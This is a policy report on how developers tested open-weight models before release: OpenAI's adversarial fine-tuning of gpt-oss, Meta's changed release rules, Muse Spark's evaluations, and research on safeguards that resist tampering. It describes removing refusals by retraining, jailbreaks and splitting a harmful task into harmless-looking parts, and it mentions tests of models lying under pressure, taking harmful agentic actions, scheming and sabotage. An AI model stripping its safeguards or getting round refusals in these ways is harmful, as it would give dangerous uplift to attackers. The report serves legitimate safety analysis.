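OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Its tests before the release included a simulated attacker with a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. Two documents describe the tests: OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and a research paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

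Developers of earlier open models had often reported only how many unsafe requests the finished model refused, which Wallace and colleagues considered inadequate. OpenAI had already found that gpt-oss-120b, as shipped, was below the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It then asked two more questions:

- Could an attacker fine-tune the model to reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity?
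- Would publishing the model significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

The question about fine-tuning concerns absolute risk, and the question about other open models concerns marginal risk. OpenAI answered no to both.

### The attacker and the comparison models

OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows machine learning well, can collect specialist data, and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It also assumed the attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is sensible because anyone who could would gain little from downloading gpt-oss.

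Compared with OpenAI, this attacker would lack expertise, data and money for failed experiments more than computing power. According to the model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum.

OpenAI's staff simulated an attacker by training gpt-oss with the company's own reinforcement learning system, which few outsiders could have matched in 2025. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then trained one version in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges. OpenAI did not release either version.

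The main hosted model in the comparison was o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High". For biology, testers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. The main open models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of which OpenAI retrained.

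### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four internal benchmarks. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves but test skills that someone making a biological weapon would need.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Trained gpt-oss against human experts | Against o3 | Against rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | Above | Below | Within the margin of error |
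| Tacit Knowledge | Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | Below their consensus answer | One point above | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Below | Below | Clearly above |

In the model card, o3 is also ahead on Tacit Knowledge. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, slightly different from the one the model card covers, and a one-point gap is too small to mean much.

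SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further benchmarks. On average, the trained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and manual attempts at misuse. Across all the tasks, it found the trained model less reliable than o3, with shallower answers.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The specialist training contributed less and did not bring the model to expert level at correcting laboratory procedures, although OpenAI had added training data aimed at that weakness. Having several copies of the model vote on an answer didn't help either.

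OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had not had its biology data halved. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. The reduction had apparently achieved little, so an attacker might also gain little by restoring the missing material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this result with studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and suggests that the effect depends on how the filtering is done.

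### Results in cybersecurity

OpenAI trained the cybersecurity version on 264 challenges from hacking competitions. Its score on unseen professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. According to the model card, it scored 3 percentage points below o3.

Testers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model must carry out a complete attack in several steps. Every model scored 0% without hints, although OpenAI classed four of the five as easy.

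Wallace and colleagues say training helped so little partly because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to use its browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, trouble with tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early. Other ways of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points.

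An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. They added an exponent, α, to the pass@k formula to allow for repeated attempts failing for the same reason:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A hypothetical model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would need 14 attempts for a 75% chance of succeeding at least once if α were 1, but about 173 if α were 0.5.

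The figure of 367 is an extrapolation. OpenAI made only 16 attempts at each challenge for the model card, so if the curve is based on similar data, the true number could be quite different. Wallace and colleagues think a well-funded attacker working in private may be able to make hundreds of attempts, but that needing so many would probably deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network.

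### Do the results justify the release?

OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and gave it a browser, but tested rival models largely unmodified. Retraining the rivals would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss's contribution look smaller, so this difference mostly strengthens the conclusion about marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues also compared the released gpt-oss, without browsing, with the rivals. On most biology tests, at least one rival already did about as well.

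The comparison with other open models depended on timing. When SecureBio ran its tests, DeepSeek R1-0528 was the strongest open model available, and the trained gpt-oss generally beat it. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and its follow-up tests found both competitive with the trained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished before their release, it would have been deciding whether to publish a model with a small lead over every open rival, even though the model's absolute risk would have been the same.

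The scores also don't measure everything a release adds. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger than gpt-oss-120b and need much more hardware, so fewer people can run them. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use and fine-tuning might affect marginal risk, but they did not measure this effect.

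Limited elicitation is a bigger problem for the conclusion about absolute risk, because any capability the testers missed makes the model look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete. The cybersecurity data, for instance, included no real, previously unknown flaws. They used simple supporting software, although other researchers had got better results by letting a model delegate parts of an attack to copies of itself. They also accept that further training on the filtered biology documents might produce larger gains than their method did.

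The measurements were also noisy. Some margins of error were several percentage points wide, about the size of the differences OpenAI was trying to detect, which makes it hard to rule out a small advance over other open models.

OpenAI left self-improvement out of its adversarial fine-tuning. It judged gpt-oss to be far below the "High" threshold in that area and thought a little more training was unlikely to change this, since the model had already been trained on many programming and research tasks. It tested the released version and one without refusals on relevant benchmarks. The reasoning seems fair for a model that trailed o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI tested its predictions about fine-tuning only in the other two areas.

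The finding that gpt-oss was below o3 in biology was also only modestly reassuring, because o3 was close to the "High" level. In July 2025 OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent, a newer hosted product, as "High" in biology. The trained gpt-oss roughly equalled o3 on SecureBio's benchmarks, so the case that it was below "High" depended heavily on its weakness at correcting laboratory procedures.

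Wallace and colleagues concluded that the added risk was small but called the results noisy. They also warned that a series of open releases could together create a dangerous level of risk even if each added little, and recommended considering absolute risk as well. In the 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from the release is limited.

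### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. The draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained in the same way.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. It added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. It declined to rerun every test with a more elaborate method of choosing the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

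OpenAI also chose not to calculate what an attacker could achieve by using a hosted model and switching to an open model whenever the hosted one refuses. It reasoned that the calculation would reveal little because hosted models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions. That is true of these benchmarks, but it leaves open how much gpt-oss would help with real harmful tasks, which hosted models are more likely to refuse.

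METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. Its review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, probably because METR considered one only partly addressed. In that recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model "High", such as which expert scores it would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

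ProtocolQA shows why the criteria for "High" matter. METR paid particular attention to it because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests in use at the time. If "High" required a model to beat experts on all four tests, o3 was below the threshold only because of its ProtocolQA score, but if three were enough, o3 had already reached it. Outsiders could check how OpenAI trained the gpt-oss model it tested and what that model scored, but not whether those scores should have stopped the release.

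METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published review. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it made one material edit at OpenAI's request, removing a comparison of the paper's draft and final versions on these same criteria. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential.

METR also notes that the tests did not cover criminals using versions of gpt-oss that others had improved. For example, a biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker could retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. A criminal could then download a stronger model without having the skill or money to make it. A test based on a criminal's own budget would not account for the start-up's work.

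### Later uses of the method

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that, to its authors' knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported worst-case fine-tuning tests before release. The paper adds that these tests have no standard procedure and that their results can depend on the training data and technical settings. Most research on removing safeguards has studied fine-tuning, although attackers can also alter a model by merging it with another one or editing its weights directly.

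OpenAI has since published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to sort content according to a safety policy. They have the same two sizes and licence as gpt-oss, according to heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier worst-case estimates still applied because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. The nine newest items on OpenAI's list of releases, dated July to early November 2026, include no announcement of another open-weight model.

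Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, ran a similar study in 2026. It published the weights of Inkling on 15 July and those of Inkling-Small on 30 July. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, early access for four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study designed to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. Of these organisations, FAR.AI tested whether the models helped with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

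Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It accepts that a release can be unsafe even if it doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. OpenAI had not measured such factors for gpt-oss. However, OpenAI also tested gpt-oss against a fixed level of danger, while Thinking Machines Lab based its decision mainly on marginal risk.

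In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues recommended requiring worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning before any open-weight release. Z.ai, a major Chinese publisher of open weights, helped write the framework and so has endorsed the practice. Meta had made a comparable promise in April.

### How the baselines have moved

The hosted model that OpenAI used as its main reference in 2025 is now far behind the frontier. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in both biology and cybersecurity, including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". Wu (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI opened Astra first to vetted business customers and placed tighter limits on some of its advanced cybersecurity functions.

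Open models have advanced too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall, but it outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This result suggests that the open models of 2025 are no longer a useful baseline. It does not establish that Kimi K3 would be "High" in cybersecurity, because rebuilding software is a different task from attacking it.

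If OpenAI repeated the study now, a model could easily pass one of its two tests and fail the other. A model much more dangerous than gpt-oss might reach the fixed "High" level but still pass the comparison with other open models, because it adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers.

A similar problem affects Tse and colleagues' recommendation to use simpler evaluations for open models that are well behind the best closed models. In 2025, such a model was very likely below "High" as well. Now that even OpenAI's cheaper hosted models are at "High", a model could be well behind the best ones and still be dangerous.

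Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace, and that releasing them safely would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. In 2025, OpenAI did not have to decide whether to publish a model that an attacker could train to that level.

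## What follows when a model is judged high-risk

In its 2025 framework, Meta's rule for a model it judged high-risk was "Do not release". In April 2026, Meta changed the rule to "Deploy with mitigations", which allows it to deploy such a model publicly if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Meta applied the new rule almost immediately, to a hosted model. An open release could meet the same condition only if the safeguards still worked after other people retrained the model.

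### Meta's two tables

The headings in Meta's 2025 table were stricter than the instructions beside them. The instruction for a high-risk model was to reduce the risk to moderate, after which Meta could release it. At the critical level, headed "Stop development", Meta would pause development and look for other obstacles between the threat scenario and the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new threat scenario to the framework and rate the model again, possibly as high-risk. If it found none, development would stay paused until Meta had adequate safeguards.

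The 2025 rule was also unclear about which releases it prohibited. The glossary defined release to include use in Meta's own products, but the testing section said only that Meta would not release a high-risk model "externally". If "externally" did not cover Meta's own products, the rule would have allowed Meta to run a high-risk model in its own apps.

In the 2026 version, the rating explicitly describes the model before safeguards. A model is high-risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that it would be a material factor. Meta may deploy such a model only after defining, implementing and validating safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". The same condition applies to deploying a critical model. The table allows Meta to continue developing a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but the text below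 it is stricter and requires the risk to be moderate or lower.

The two versions also differ on who decides. The 2025 version left the decision to a "leadership team" whose members it did not name. In the current version, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating. One passage allows either of them to approve a deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Meta's board oversees compliance, but no one outside the company has to approve the decision.

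### The rules elsewhere

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to release a dangerous model if it has adequate safeguards. At the "High" level, the safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys the model. At "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as a hosted model even though it had reached "Critical". The internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

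Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Under version 3.0 of its framework, since replaced, a company governance body had to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards were adequate, before a model that reached a misuse threshold could become generally available. In the February 2025 version, the company justified protecting weights from theft on the grounds that a person who has them may be able to remove the safeguards and use the dangerous capabilities. That reason applies equally to publishing the weights.

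Under Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, which sets no danger level of its own, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market, and assess the risks again.

| Text | At the highest level | At the level below | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | "Stop development" | "Do not release"; reduce risk to moderate | A leadership team |
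| Meta, 2026 | "Develop with mitigations" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Halt development until a Critical standard of safeguards exists | Deploy only with sufficient safeguards | OpenAI's leadership |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (replaced) | General release only with an approved safety case | No separate level | A company governance body |
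| The Code | Proceed only if risks are acceptable | Same rule | The signatory |

Of these rules, only Meta's old headings name a level of danger at which a company must keep the weights private. Under the others, the test is whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Could a high-risk open model pass?

The argument that it could not runs as follows:

1. Safeguards must hold against an attacker who has the access that the release provides.
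2. A person who holds the weights can retrain the model and run it without the developer's filters.
3. For an open release, therefore, only safeguards that survive retraining can lower the rating.
4. Nobody has shown that a safeguard can survive retraining by a capable and well-funded attacker.
5. A model that is high-risk before safeguards therefore remains high-risk if the developer publishes its weights.

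Meta's rules on adversaries and the Code's rule on safeguards both support the first premise. OpenAI's framework leads to a similar conclusion. Its appendix describes three ways to argue that malicious users cannot do severe harm: the model resists their attempts to get help, OpenAI detects and stops them, or only trusted people have access. Releasing the weights publicly rules out the last two, so the argument would depend entirely on the model's resistance.

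Many attackers could not retrain a model themselves, which is one objection to the second premise, but they can use models that other people have modified. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards deliberately removed. These are available even to small groups with low or moderate skill, such as those in Meta's first biological threat scenario.

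Obstacles outside the model also reduce the risk. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra points out that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker must still obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. RAND's proposed defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting misuse early. However, Meta may already consider access to materials and laboratories when it rates a model. It should not count the same obstacle again as a safeguard that lowers the rating.

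A model judged high-risk for cybersecurity has a better chance of being cleared for release, because the developer can reduce the danger before publishing the weights. When a model reaches Meta's cyber threshold, Meta promises to consider giving defenders access first, including major software providers and widely used open-source projects. They could then repair flaws in their software, and an attacker cannot undo those repairs by retraining the model. But the repairs have to reach the people who run the software, and the model may find new flaws in later versions.

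A strict rule can also hinder defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach by OpenAI agents, the safeguards on advanced closed models blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. This is a reason to accept some risk from open models, but it doesn't make their safeguards harder to remove.

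### What a refusal score measures

For chemical and biological risks, Meta's main evidence that safeguards work is how often a model refuses. In one example, Meta uses BioTIER, SecureBio's set of prompts about dangerous biology. A model that is high-risk before safeguards must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. It must also do so at least 40% of the time under each of a typical set of attacks designed to get past refusals.

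Version 1 of BioTIER has 501 prompts, so a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to 100 of them, or to 300 when under attack. If the model refused 40% of the time and each attempt were independent, a person would have a 94% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer in three tries.

These marks make some sense for a hosted model because it has other protections besides refusal, whereas published weights have only refusal.

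Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an open release is safe, because further training can remove the refusals, as Wallace and colleagues found with gpt-oss. Meta says it may raise the BioTIER marks where the deployment increases the risk, but raising a mark from 80% to 99% would not prevent that. A useful mark for open weights would limit what the model can do after a specified amount of hostile training.

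Meta's example thresholds for loss of control have the same limitation. On a test of whether models lie under pressure, a model with certain capabilities must score at least 40% for honesty. On another, which gives it chances to take harmful actions as an agent, it must take them no more than 50% of the time. Further training can also change these tendencies, sometimes without the user intending it.

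### Safeguards that survive retraining

Researchers have tried two main ways to make models resist tampering. One is to train a finished model so that later training has trouble restoring a dangerous ability. The other is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

Tamirisa and colleagues took the first approach in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They simulated fine-tuning attacks while training the model, and rewarded it for remaining bad at dangerous tasks afterwards. In their tests on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the protection withstood many attacks, some lasting thousands of training steps. It also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from roughly 67% to 55%.

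Later that year, Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and an earlier one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the tests could make the protections fail, including changes a real attacker might make without trying to defeat them. A defence may therefore look durable only because its developers tested it against a narrow set of attacks. Qi and colleagues recommended that researchers state exactly which attacks a defence has withstood and avoid broader claims.

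Filtering the training data has produced stronger results. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data with text about dangerous biology removed. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training defences had withstood. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

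The main weakness of filtering was that the model could still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. Filtering therefore helps most against people who lack the information, and less against those who have the documents but need help understanding them.

The largest attack in the study also took little computing, about 1.2×10^19 operations by the rule of six operations per weight per token. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in under nine hours, which would cost less than $20 at $2 an hour. Collecting 300 million tokens of specialist text would be much harder than paying for the computing. Still, the result does not show that filtering would stop an attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

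Results from filtering the training data of small models may not carry over to large ones. A more capable model may be able to infer the missing facts from what it does know. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss seems to have achieved little. Filtering is also poorly suited to cybersecurity, because the skills for finding software flaws overlap with those for fixing them and with ordinary programming.

RAND researchers tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found that their capabilities were comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra considers tamper-resistant safeguards ideal, but thinks it is unclear whether developers will ever achieve them. She adds that closed models can also be tampered with, so a biosecurity strategy should not depend on any single protection.

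The fourth premise therefore holds for now, at least in biology. Filtering could still make an open release possible. If it works well enough, the model will do badly even after Meta's testers train it in the dangerous field, and Meta will rate it "moderate or lower" from the start. The rule for high-risk models, which in practice leads mainly to hosted release, would then never apply.

### Muse Spark as a hosted model

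Meta's new framework is dated 7 April 2026, and the company launched Muse Spark the next day. Fortune (2026) described the model as even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions. Mark Zuckerberg had given a more general safety reason in July 2025, writing that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, gives the evidence for launching the model. Meta rated the model high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, because it could not rule out that the model could contribute substantially to its threat scenarios. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control risks as "moderate or lower". With safeguards in place, it rated the chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower" too.

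Much of the case for the high rating came from tests of "bottlenecks", steps that would otherwise stop an attacker, such as making a chemical agent or planning its release. Meta used a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and compared it with unnamed open-weight models. It called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half of the available points on an expert's marking scheme. The strongest open model did about as well as Muse Spark:

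| Type of task | Muse Spark: tasks at or above "possibly enabling" | Strongest open model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk even though it could have used these results to argue that the model added little to what people could already download. This suggests that Meta was applying something close to an absolute standard. The models had no tools in these tests, so Meta treats the scores as a lower bound. Experts disagreed about how to design the tasks and what score would show that a model could help a real attacker.

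The safeguards easily passed Meta's refusal thresholds. Meta AI, the product that runs on Muse Spark, refused 98% of the BioTIER prompts. Under five standard attacks that did not adapt to the model's answers, its refusal rate ranged from about 93% to 99%. In a broader test of forbidden requests, an attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered the model without Meta AI's additional filters.

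The 98% figure describes the whole hosted product, not the weights alone. Meta also left out tests of malicious fine-tuning because it assumed users had no access to the weights. It postponed a full assessment of new kinds of biological weapon, which it considered less relevant to a product without an API. This is consistent with Meta's rules for a hosted release, but it means the April report could not have justified publishing the weights.

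Muse Spark also shows the limits of filtering pretraining data. Meta said it had filtered the data, but the version of the model without safety training still did well enough for a high-risk rating. It scored 47.7% on the loss-of-control test of harmful actions, just under the 50% limit that Meta gives as an example.

### The weights of Muse Spark 1.2

For Meta's later hosted models, the June *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* again found a high risk before safeguards, and the July *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* could not rule one out in either chemistry and biology or cybersecurity.

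Meta returned to open weights with a smaller family of models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model designed to run on a laptop, on 10 August. Meta trained it to learn from the larger Muse Spark. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as "moderate or lower". A model with that rating is easier to release openly because it does not need safeguards that survive retraining.

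On the same day, Meta said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models needed to compete with Chinese ones. Neither argument is about whether this model was safe to publish. Meta also announced the plan more than two months before the release. If it had not finished its tests by then, the announcement made it more awkward to act on a bad result.

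Meta published the weights on 15 October. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) says Meta released it with support for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and said the model passed release criteria derived from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The April document has a different title, so Meta may have used a newer text, or Mint may have reported the name imprecisely.

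If the April rules still applied, the model could have passed in three ways. It might have stayed below the high level even after Meta trained it in dangerous fields. It might have reached that level but had safeguards that withstood retraining, which would be a major technical advance. Or Meta might have decided that the model was not a material factor because people could already download something similar.

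The first explanation would need strong evidence, because three months earlier Meta could not rule out that version 1.1 had reached the high level. The third would mean that Meta had moved towards a marginal standard after rating Muse Spark high-risk in April even though a comparable open model existed. Extra safety training is not a sufficient explanation unless its effects survive further training by other people. The model's scores after hostile fine-tuning, together with the size of the budget Meta gave its testers, would settle the question.

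### Gemma and Grok

When Google released the open model Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said that the model's stronger performance in science had prompted specific tests of its potential for misuse in making harmful substances, and that the results indicated a low level of risk. Like Muse Glimmer, Gemma 3 was therefore released on the grounds that the model itself was not very dangerous. Google has kept its most capable Gemini models hosted.

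xAI seems to have relied more on a model's age. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, and Elon Musk described it as the company's best model of the previous year. He said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. Waiting may reduce the marginal risk, but an old model is no less capable than it was at launch.

xAI's Risk Management Framework of the same month also used a refusal mark. Its criterion for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This is stricter than Meta's 80%, but it has the same weakness for published weights.

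### A weaker promise or a more exact one?

Critics of Meta's change can argue that the old headings, "Stop development" and "Do not release", made the default clear to employees and the public, and that anyone who wanted an exception had to justify it. The new headings imply that work will continue. The timing also looks bad, because Meta dropped "Do not release" the day before it launched Muse Spark, which it had rated high-risk before safeguards. Meta must have known a good deal about the model's test results when it finished the new text.

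Meta can reply that the old rule already allowed it to release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate, and that the new rule describes the procedure more accurately. Meta also lowered some of the triggers. In 2025, its main cyberattack scenario required a model to automate a complete break-in at an organisation with state-of-the-art defences. The 2026 scenario requires only a substantial contribution to an attack on an organisation with typical defences. The second biological outcome now includes chemical weapons. More models should therefore count as high-risk, and Meta must now publish its reasons for releasing them.

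The second reading is more convincing for hosted models, because a rule that applies earlier and requires tested safeguards may prevent more harm than a ban that Meta could avoid by rating a model as moderate risk. At the critical level, the new promise is weaker than the old one. The old text kept development on hold until Meta had adequate safeguards, while the new table refers to undefined "acceptable levels".

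For open weights, the change matters less if Meta applies its rules on adversaries strictly. No safeguard is known to survive determined retraining, so "Deploy with mitigations" should then have the same result as "Do not release". But the old wording stated that result explicitly, while under the new wording two executives must work it out each time, at a company that has publicly committed to open models.

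## Fine-tuning access, modified models and later changes of release form

A company rates a model for its planned release, but the rating can go out of date without anyone building a new model. The company may later let customers fine-tune the model on its servers or publish weights it had kept private, and outsiders may retrain weights they have downloaded. Meta launched its Muse Spark family as a hosted product in April, when Fortune reported that selected partners would also get a private preview of a programming interface. About six months later, the family included a public download, Muse Spark Open.

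### Selling fine-tuning while keeping the weights

A developer that hosts fine-tuning can limit the service to customers it has checked, search their training examples for dangerous material, and refuse a job. It can test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. Once the model is running, the developer can still apply its filters and logging to it, and can delete it without affecting other customers.

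A developer that offers fine-tuning knows less about the models it serves, because its safety tests covered the model it trained and each customer's variant is slightly different. No developer could spend weeks testing each of thousands of variants, so the checks have to be short and mostly automatic. Research has repeatedly found that a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes when the training examples contain nothing harmful. A developer that only screens the examples will therefore miss some unsafe variants.

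OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to treating the launch of a fine-tuning service as a separate release decision, because "enabling finetuning" can bring a model back under review. Meta has no separate deployment type for hosted fine-tuning, but it promises to update its public report if it deploys a model "with more affordances relative to prior versions". Affordances are what a model's setup makes possible, such as using tools. A new fine-tuning service should count, but Meta does not mention it as an example.

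The same test results can still lead to different decisions about fine-tuning access and weight release. If training in a dangerous field raised a model to Meta's "high" risk level, Meta might be able to offer fine-tuning behind filters that block dangerous answers, but those filters would not work as a safeguard once users could download the weights.

The Code has no specific rule on fine-tuning services. Signatories must set trigger points for extra, lighter tests during a model's life, and the European Commission suggests defining these points by user access or affordances, among other things. A provider could make the launch of a fine-tuning service a trigger point, but it doesn't have to.

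Once a developer has published a model's weights, other companies can sell fine-tuning too. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had published. Moonshot said Cursor used a training and hosting platform run by another company, Fireworks AI (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). In such an arrangement, the host decides how carefully to screen the training data, because a developer's safety framework binds only the developer.

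### Meta's rule on modifications

Section 3.3.1 of Meta's 2026 framework covers "non-material" modifications, such as minor fine-tuning or a new tool, that increase a model's capabilities in a risk area. Meta presumes the modified model has the same risk rating as the original and requires at least equivalent safeguards.

Meta requires a new public report for larger changes: new models trained from scratch, significant updates that use substantially more computing or cross a risk threshold, and changes that materially increase dangerous capabilities, which may include adding code execution or a new type of input. Meta gives no figures for "substantial" or "material". It compares an update's computing with the total for the last version with a published report, so small updates can add up and trigger a new one. It does not set a similar baseline for increases in capability.

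Carrying safeguards over from one model to another makes sense for Meta's own variants. Muse Spark Contemplating does more reasoning before it answers than the original Muse Spark. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* relies on the chemical and biological safeguards Meta had already validated for Muse Spark. Meta controlled both models and could apply the same filters to each.

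When someone outside Meta modifies downloaded weights, nobody is in a position to carry out this rule. Meta doesn't have the modified copy and may not know it exists. The person who modified it hasn't agreed to follow Meta's framework, and may have changed the model specifically to remove its safeguards. A company that hosts the modified version could add filters, but Meta's framework doesn't require it to.

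The presumption about the rating is also unreliable here, because someone with better data than Meta's testers might make the model more capable than they did. A criminal could then use that person's improved version, as METR noted about gpt-oss.

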